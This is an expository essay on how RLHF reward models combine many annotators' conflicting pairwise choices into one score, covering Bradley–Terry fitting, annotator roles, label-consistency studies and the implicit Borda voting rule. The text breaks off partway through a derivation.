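# Preference Aggregation and Collective Interests in Learned Reward Models

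## How many people's judgements become one reward score

A large language model starts as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions instead of continuing them, and to give answers that people find good. Nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer, but people are much better at recognising one than at defining one, and an influential training method relies on this. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person picks, and fit a second model to these choices. The second model gives any answer to a prompt a single score, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

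In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators pick between two answers, and each recorded pick is called a pairwise comparison. The model that produces the numerical scores is called the reward model. The language model being trained is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

Annotators disagree, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so the fitting procedure has to combine their conflicting judgements somehow. Any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one ranking, score or choice is an aggregation rule, so RLHF contains one. People dispute which rule it is, whether it is a good one, and whether any such rule can capture a group's interests. All three questions depend on the details of how RLHF works.

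### One prompt, five annotators

OpenAI established the standard recipe in 2022 with a model named InstructGPT. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the approximate sizes of the datasets. The developers first fine-tuned a base model on roughly 10,000 instructions paired with good responses, since a base model asked for the capital of France may simply go on to ask for the capital of Germany. They then collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error towards higher reward, on 31,000 prompts.

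Lambert illustrates differences of style with a prompt from a user who has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. A blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warm answer acknowledges the stress and suggests one quick practice run and then rest. Suppose five annotators see both answers, and three pick the warm one and two the blunt one.

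The developer now has five records, each containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but no reason for the choice. One of the two dissenters may think bluntness is more respectful, and the other may have clicked carelessly at the end of a long shift, but their records are identical. Annotators also usually work from detailed written instructions about which styles or values to prioritise, so a choice may reflect the annotator's taste or the developer's.

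Some information is lost before fitting begins. An early Anthropic interface let annotators rate on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was than the other, but the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss. Public datasets also differ in whether they record who made each choice. MultiPref has an identifier for each annotator, while HelpSteer2 does not. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), reports that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner. In the example, this would leave a single record in favour of the warm answer and no record of the two dissenting votes.

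### Fitting the reward model

To get from picks to numbers, developers assume that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_1$ scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score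 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers.

The developer then looks for scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit, averaged over all records. For one record the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is about 0.13. If the two are level it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer trails by two points it is 2.13. Minimising the loss thus pushes chosen answers up and rejected answers down. The order of the two scores matters. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print an equivalent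 formula with the scores swapped, and anyone who minimised that version would train a model to favour the rejected answers.

For the five records about the panicking speaker alone, the total loss is smallest when the model predicts a 60% chance of picking the warm answer. That requires a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. If the developer had kept only the majority's verdict, the warm answer would win every time in the data. The loss would then keep falling as the lead grew, and only other data or stopping training early would limit the lead.

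Developers fit all the scores together by training a single reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can score answers that no annotator has seen. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores must simultaneously generalize to new answers, to new prompts, and from the annotators who happened to take part to a much wider population of users. The fit is loose even on comparisons similar to the training data. In the studies that Lambert and colleagues reviewed, reward models agreed with human choices roughly 60 to 75% of the time.

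When people compare only two answers, the gap between the fitted scores corresponds to how the vote split. If there are more answers, the scores rank them, under idealised conditions, in the same order as the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks options by how often they beat the others on average.

### Training the policy against the score

The developer now has a number for every answer and trains the policy to make that number high, within limits:

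$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is its probability distribution over answers to prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's answers. The first term is therefore the average score. The second penalises the policy for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strong this penalty is.

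Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. A policy that chases the score without restraint ends up with answers that score high for bad reasons, a failure known as over-optimisation. But the penalty also has a consequence for disagreement. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

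In words, the trained policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta$ for the reciprocal of this quantity, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

In the example of the panicking speaker, suppose that the starting model gives the warm and blunt answers equally often and gives no others. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the warm answer 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 98% of the time. Developers adjust $\beta$ to keep training stable, but here lowering it turns a three-to-two split among five people into nearly uniform answers for users. Halpern and colleagues make the more general point that when the penalty is weak, small aggregation errors in the reward model can cause large shifts in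 behaviour.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, rearranges the last formula so that $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ replaces the score in the logistic loss. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparison records, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The loss still pools records from many people, so what follows about pooling also applies to DPO.

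### From one person's feedback to pooled labels

The mathematics behind reward models developed around a single person's judgements. In TAMER, an early method that Lambert counts among the forerunners of RLHF, a human trainer scored an agent's actions and the system learned to predict the scores. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots became the main reference for the method, described learning from a human overseer who compares short clips of behaviour. Lambert and colleagues trace the justification for treating preferences as numbers to the older utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which also concerns one individual's choices. When developers moved to language models, they hired many annotators, pooled their labels and kept the same formula. Lambert and colleagues point out that this practice presumes without argument that one model can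 successfully represent many users' preferences.

For one person, the Bradley–Terry model has a natural reading. The annotator has a stable utility for each answer, meaning a number for how much they favour it, and each choice adds a random disturbance to that number. With a suitable distribution for the disturbances (the Gumbel distribution), the logistic formula follows exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out what happens with $n$ annotators. Each annotator $i$ has their own utilities and hence their own probability $P_i$ of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the training data reflect the average:

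$$\bar{P}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{P_1(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) + \dots + P_n(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{n}$$

The developer then fits one set of scores to $\bar{P}$, as if it described a single, rather indecisive person.

Often no single set of scores can reproduce the pooled choices of several annotators. Suppose Ana and Ben compare three answers, A, B and C. Ana's utilities are 4, 2 and 0, Ben's are 0, 2 and 0, and each annotator's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. When their choices are pooled, A and B come out level, and B beats C 88% of the time. Scores that matched both results would predict that A also beats C 88% of the time, but in the pooled data it does so only 74% of the time, because Ben is indifferent between A and C. More data would not remove this mismatch. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise that depends on the loss function.

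Defenders of pooling treat disagreement between annotators as noise. They hold that one answer to the prompt is better, that annotators perceive this imperfectly, and that combining many judgements cancels the errors, much as repeating a measurement does. Critics accept that this works where people largely agree. But if annotators hold different views of how an assistant should behave, they argue, there may be no error to cancel, and fitting one score determines whose view prevails and by how much. The critics consider this a collective decision that developers make without saying so.

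Some researchers build their methods on the view that disagreement among annotators is noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a "ground-truth" label for each comparison and a reliability score for each annotator, then uses the scores to weight each record in training. *RE-PO* (2025) also estimates reliability, and among the 227 annotators of MultiPref it finds a high-reliability majority and a tail of annotators whose choices it gives less weight. With this method, length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, rose from 36.7 to 41.1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 28.8 to 31.8 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. But scores from a single automated judge don't show whether a method discounts only careless annotators or also careful ones with minority tastes, and a method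 that discounts both may well score higher.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. Giving each annotator a reliability number relaxes this assumption only slightly. A low number means that an annotator follows the common ranking erratically, and the model cannot represent someone who reliably follows a different ranking.

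*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets in which several people rated the same answer, and finds that the ratings often fall into separate, polarised groups. If people agreed on a verdict and differed only through random slips, their ratings would more likely form a single cluster with some spread. The finding therefore suggests that disagreement is not only noise, but it does not show whether the groups hold different values or merely read the rating instructions differently.

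### Where human comparisons still enter training

Laboratories still use human comparisons, but they have added other signals. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. For many other prompts, a language model judges the responses (AI feedback), sometimes using a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. One example of combining signals is the 2025 recipe for DeepSeek R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning at scale on problems with checkable solutions, and in a last stage combined such problems with reward models for general preferences.

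The view that disagreement between raters is noise is most plausible for checkable tasks such as arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of who marks it. As those tasks move to automatic checking, preference data are left to cover tone, tact, length and the handling of delicate requests, where the idea of a single correct answer is much harder to defend.

Anthropic's documents confirm that people still make comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, states that the company engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains the same statement. Neither card gives the number of workers, the share of training that depends on their choices, or how Anthropic combines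 those choices.

OpenAI discloses less on this point. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under the European Union's AI Act, lists as training data users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data, and data that vendors and experienced professionals created for the company. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, but the filing does not specify whether the interactions include such choices. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model attributes improvements in alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to "grading during reinforcement learning", but does not specify who or what does the grading.

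Lambert reports that NVIDIA mixes purchased human comparisons with AI feedback in several recent models, and that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He adds that the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models is unknown outside the companies. His rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisier but less biased than AI-generated preferences. This is a reason to keep paying for human data, though the rule is phrased in the terms of the noise view.

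AI feedback replaces many annotators with one judge applying one set of principles. Anthropic pioneered this approach under the name Constitutional AI. In the original version, a model compared pairs of answers against written principles and picked the less harmful one, and the training used no human data on harmlessness. The company's constitution has since grown into a long document about Claude's intended values and character, and Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. People still have to choose the principles and decide what happens when two of them conflict. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the aggregation problem reappears among the people who write the constitution and those they consult, who in one Anthropic experiment included members of the public.

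## What an annotator's choice expresses: preference, judgement or interest

Whether a rule for combining people's choices is good depends on what those choices express. Five friends deciding where to eat and five jurors considering a charge of theft can both split three to two, but the friends report what they want, while the jurors report what they believe happened. A juror who votes for the outcome she prefers is doing the job badly. RLHF records do not include the reasons for a choice, so they do not show whether it expresses a preference or a judgement.

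### Four things a choice can mean

An annotator comparing a warm and a blunt reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation may choose the blunt one because reassurance from software irritates her. Her choice then expresses a preference between answers. If she is instructed to choose the more supportive reply, she will probably pick the warm one, and her choice is then a judgement against a standard. She can judge correctly without caring for the standard, much as a teacher can give a high mark to an essay whose thesis he dislikes.

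Her welfare is different again. If she had to give the talk herself, the better reply for her would be whichever one got her to rehearse and sleep, and she could easily be mistaken about which that is. She may also hold an all-things-considered view, which weighs her own liking and benefit against everything else she thinks relevant. She might believe that a product with millions of users should not encourage anxious people to come to it for comfort, and so favour the blunt reply even though the warm one would do her more good tonight. (What a group has an interest in is a further question, which none of these four settles by itself.)

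*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes similar distinctions. It defines a welfare preference as one that concerns only outcomes affecting the person's own welfare, and an all-things-considered preference as one that concerns overall goodness, including moral and social considerations. An elicited preference is any preference that an alignment method draws out of people. The term describes only where the data came from, so an elicited preference may be a welfare preference, an all-things-considered preference, or a judgement against a standard, which the paper calls a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement.

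Satisfying even a welfare preference may not make a person better off. Economists often treat preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, but Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, mentions two standard objections: people can want something because they are misinformed, and they can adapt their wants to poor circumstances.

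These distinctions affect what a count of votes can show. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most users say yes. If the developer cares about users' immediate welfare, counting every answer equally seems reasonable. If the developer wants to know whether the model should do this, all things considered, the count is poor evidence because the question left out the law and writers' interests. They suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto in that case.

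Their other example concerns harmfulness. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a majority verdict of "harmless" reflects what they missed and has little to do with anyone's welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving more say to the people such content affects most directly, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm.

On one view, RLHF data typically consist of judgements against a standard, even though researchers call them preferences. Annotators answer questions such as how well a reply follows the instructions, so their choices are evidence of what makes a good reply rather than reports of what they want as users. This is plausible for datasets with written criteria, but not for all others. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, presents feedback from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers who received no guidelines on what makes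 a response good, so their ratings could easily express taste. A developer who pools both kinds of data mixes tastes with judgements, and treating disagreement as error makes sense only for the judgements.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Even if a developer knows exactly what an annotator meant, it is still unclear why the developer should act on it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, each of which gives annotators a different role.

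Annotators in the extension role judge cases that the designers lack the time to judge, and try to answer as the designers would. Those in the evidence role give the designers new information. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or what a community believes, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Those in the authority role help to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population.

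When designers and annotators disagree, how the designers should respond depends on the annotators' role. Suppose the designers think the blunt reply is better and the annotators pick the warm one. If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, they have made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them. If the annotators supply evidence, the designers should become less confident, though they may have stronger evidence for the blunt reply. If the annotators have authority, the designers have a reason to comply even if they remain convinced that the annotators are wrong.

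Coyne argues that each role calls for a different annotation process:

| Role | Selecting annotators | Instructing them | Checking their work | Aggregating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Choose people who judge as the designers do | Ask which answer best fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement between annotators | One verdict per item is usually enough |
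| Evidence about facts | Choose people with relevant knowledge | Ask what is true, given what they know | Measure agreement between annotators | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | Draw a representative sample, or find people who know the community well | Ask what most people would find offensive | Avoid both tests, since disagreement may be real | Keep the share of annotators on each side |
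| Authority | Draw a random, representative sample | Ask what the system should be able to produce | Avoid both tests | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The advice on facts relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and larger panels do better. A developer who wants a fact can therefore record only the majority's answer. The vote count matters, though, when the question is what a community thinks. A three-to-two split suggests that about 60% of people take offence, and recording only "offensive" loses that estimate.

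Majority rule has a different justification when annotators have authority. People who lose one vote can more easily accept the result if they have a fair chance of winning others, but a minority that loses every time has no such reason to accept it.

The roles of extension and authority are incompatible. Annotators can represent the public only if they are independent of the designers, and designers destroy that independence when they select annotators who agree with them or overrule those who don't. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators cannot aim at both what the designers think and what is true unless the two coincide. Coyne allows an exception for designers who simply want the system to track the facts or the community's view, since annotators then serve them best by attending to those. Evidence and authority combine most easily. Coyne borrows a comparison with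 juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts choose jurors at random.

Authority is the hardest of these roles to defend. The developer pays the annotators, writes their instructions and chooses the questions, so it is hard to see what independent authority they could have. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that then act independently of them, and that a developer could delegate decisions in the same way. This shows that such authority is possible, but it would require a representative panel and a developer that had agreed to be bound. That agreement would do little to limit the developer if it could withdraw after an unwelcome result, and Coyne concedes that developers seldom give such consent explicitly.

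Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different kinds of question. Extension suits questions of style, because a company may decide for itself whether its product sounds excited or neutral. Questions about drug doses need evidence about facts, and questions about swear words in song lyrics need evidence about a community. Whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy is a matter for authority. Tone and politically delicate requests make up much of what automatic checks leave to human comparisons, and on this view they should not go through the same process. But training on a single score requires weighing the separate results against one another, and Coyne accepts that choosing the weights again raises the question of whether designers, evidence or the public should decide.

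### How two papers from 2022 used their annotators

Two early papers on RLHF for language models treated annotators differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, names the researchers among those the model is aligned to: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The procedure fits this. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne classes the paper as extension, which simplifies a little, since the researchers also acknowledge the influence of the contractors and of the customers whose prompts they used.

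An annotator's choice may reveal little about the annotator, as the InstructGPT instructions show. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore pick a helpful but risky answer over a cautious one for training, and reverse the choice for evaluation, without any change of taste or opinion.

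The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If their role was to extend the researchers' judgement, their disagreements were failures to imitate it. Yet the researchers suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, annotators from that group might deserve more weight. That suggestion makes sense only if annotators supply evidence or have authority.

Anthropic's researchers gave annotators more discretion. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest of two replies or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They relied largely on their own intuitions about what these words meant. The researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. The researchers later found that they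 agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Coyne reads this as evidence, but it is not obvious what it is evidence of. At one stage roughly 20 prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data, and a group that small cannot show what a community thinks. The choices were also weak evidence about facts. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check much, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. When annotators are more likely to be wrong than right, the jury theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. For example, if each of five annotators has a 30% chance of catching a dead link and rejecting the reply, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

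Coyne finds signs in both papers that annotators were given conflicting roles. OpenAI asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that it wanted independent evidence. It also told contractors to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose understanding of these words to apply. One contractor might follow company policy and another her own conscience, which Coyne calls fragmentation. Coyne also warns that developers may misdescribe whose judgement they have used. Coyne's criticism of Anthropic is less convincing. Coyne objects that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases diluted the workers' own judgement, but Anthropic's researchers describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

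### Whether the labels express anything stable

Coyne, like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, assumes that an annotator's choice expresses something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often does not. They draw on six decades of research into how people answer questions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no stable opinion. Psychologists later showed that people often construct a preference while answering, so describing the same outcome as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices.

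Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task. The fourth category is genuine preference.

The researchers propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. An annotator with a genuine preference should answer similarly when an item is repeated on another occasion, when the question is reworded, when the two responses are shown in reverse order, and when different items involve the same value. But if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass all four tests while answering different questions.

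The researchers looked for inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and one from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In the second, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator scored identical exchanges with the same model at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave the same ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These counts describe only the inconsistent cases, not all labels. The classification also depended on the researchers' own sense of what people could have preferences about. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar content as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of a preference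 anyone might have about a greeting.

In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each annotator's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. On the four pairs where one prompt seemed worse, 7.9% of the paired ratings were in the wrong order by more than 15 points. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one of these decisions is debatable because it equates a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them" with a request for detailed steps.

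They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. They also find that less consistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. If inconsistency were random error around a shared view, it should not be associated with lower ratings.

The details make both headline figures less dramatic. The 13-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. To test the verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five annotators and took the majority's view on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels from the whole pool, panels from the more consistent half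 reversed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 (7.3%). These percentages add up to almost exactly the headline 18.6%. If that is where the headline figure comes from, removing the inconsistent annotators flips about one verdict in nine rather than one in five.

There is also a problem with how this part of the analysis measures inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues group prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculate for annotator $a$ and theme $t$

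$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The ratio is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme divided by the average variance of equally large random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A value near 1 means the ratings vary as much within the theme as they do across prompts in general.

But the PluriHarms prompts range by design from benign to harmful. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm at 90 will look more consistent and, on average, stricter than one who distinguishes a worried question about warning signs from a request for methods. This could produce at least part of the correlation between inconsistency and leniency, even if both annotators had stable views.

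The choice of prompts may also explain the flipped verdicts. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm range because they wanted cases on which people disagree. If 52% of annotators score a prompt above 50, a random panel of five will have a majority above 50 only about 54% of the time, so a small change in the pool can reverse the usual verdict. A comparison with randomly chosen halves of the annotators would show how many verdicts flip by chance, but the simulation compares only the full pool, the more consistent half and the less consistent half.

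Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording, though carelessness might also explain some of it. Demographic and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so developers cannot screen for it in advance. They leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

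Harm ratings are judgements against a standard, so whether they reflect genuine preferences is not quite the right test. But unstable judgements are still poor evidence, and the annotator who rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0 was wrong about at least one of them. The repeated ratings show that some labels carry little information about what an annotator thinks, and developers cannot tell which ones from a single rating. They could learn more with little extra work by asking annotators to rate a few items twice.

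Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms also reflects differences between annotators rather than noise. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones. The effects are small, and annotators' traits alone explain about 2% of the variance in ratings.

### What people say they want

Another way to learn what people want from an assistant is to ask them. PRISM participants imagined instructing an AI how to behave and described in a few sentences what it should and should not do. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed all 1,500 answers, from people in 75 countries. One researcher coded the answers against an adapted list of values, recording whether each value a person mentioned was wanted, rejected or mixed. A second person independently coded a tenth of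 the answers, and a language model coded all of them. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 between the two people and 0.51 between the first researcher and the model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with reliable sources or expert backing, others wanted all sides of an issue so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims without "political correctness". These requests can conflict, and a single score for truthfulness would then have to favour one of them.

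On other matters, people asked for opposite things. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of those who mentioned guardrails (limits on what the AI will discuss or do), 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Many people also attached conditions that a choice between two replies cannot record, such as that the AI should never sound human unless the user asks for it.

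The answers averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Someone who did not mention truthfulness may well have taken it for granted. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from the Global South. The study shows that people's wishes conflict, but it did not test what a reward model learns from them, so its conclusion that RLHF loses these differences is an inference.

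Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that users may make models less truthful without knowing it, because they sometimes pick answers with more errors. They checked the factual claims in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Twelve responses contained factual claims, 9 of those had at least one error, and in 2 instances the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two choices are too few to establish a pattern, and the 49% figure describes the whole sample, not those two users. Anthropic's crowdworkers are a better example, since they often preferred replies with dead links even though they were instructed to reward honesty.

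People in these cases did not necessarily prefer falsehoods. Most of the errors in the PRISM conversations were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented title by a real author, and people who miss an error may pick the reply that seems more accurate to them. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Their choices depended on what they knew and believed as well as on what they wanted, and a reward model fitted to those choices cannot separate these influences.

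## The voting rule hidden in the standard reward model

Annotators' choices may express tastes, judgements or mistakes, but the Bradley–Terry fit combines them all in the same way. With enough data and no constraints on the scores, it ranks answers by the Borda rule. Few developers choose this rule deliberately. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that it comes with the training objective even when designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

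Under the Borda rule, each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option that the voter places below it. The option with the most points wins.

### Five people and three colours

Suppose a chatbot must name the best colour out of red, green and blue. Two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for maximal lotteries, a randomised voting rule.

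Red earns two points from each of its two supporters and one from each of the other three people, for a total of 7. Blue earns 6 points, all from its three supporters, and green earns 2, so red wins under the Borda rule. But blue is the first choice of three of the five people and beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the majority winner.

Now suppose a developer asks all five people about all three pairs and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the answers. Only the gaps between scores matter, so green's score can be 0. The best fit then gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. These scores imply the following predictions:

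| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model misses all three shares by about 18 percentage points, and it predicts the wrong winner between red and blue. This would not happen if red and blue were the only answers. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that a logistic fit to a single pair always favors the majority's choice. The errors arise when the same scores have to fit several pairs at once.

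The model does get the averages right. In the data, red wins 40% of the votes against blue and 100% against green, an average of 70%. The model's two predictions for red, 58% and 82%, also average 70%. Blue's average is 60% in both the data and the model, and green's is 20% in both. The proof of the Borda result explains why the averages match.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Take one prompt with a finite set of possible answers. Assume that the developer knows, for every pair of answers $y$ and $z$, the share $\bar{P}(y \succ z)$ of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and gives all pairs equal weight. Assume also that the developer can give each answer any score, whatever the other scores are. The loss from fitting the scores $r$ is then

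$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} \bar{P}(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

where the sum includes each pair in both orders.

To find the best scores, differentiate the loss with respect to the score of one answer, $r(y)$. For each rival $z$, two terms of the sum contain $r(y)$: one for the people who prefer $y$ and one for those who prefer $z$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, which equals $\sigma(-t)$, so the two terms contribute

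$$-\bar{P}(y \succ z)\big[1 - \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] + \bar{P}(z \succ y)\,\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

Since $\bar{P}(z \succ y) = 1 - \bar{P}(y \succ z)$, most of this cancels and leaves $\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - \bar{P}(y \succ z)$, the predicted share minus the actual share. Adding up over all rivals gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - \bar{P}(y \succ z)\Big]$$

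At the best fit this derivative is zero for every answer, so

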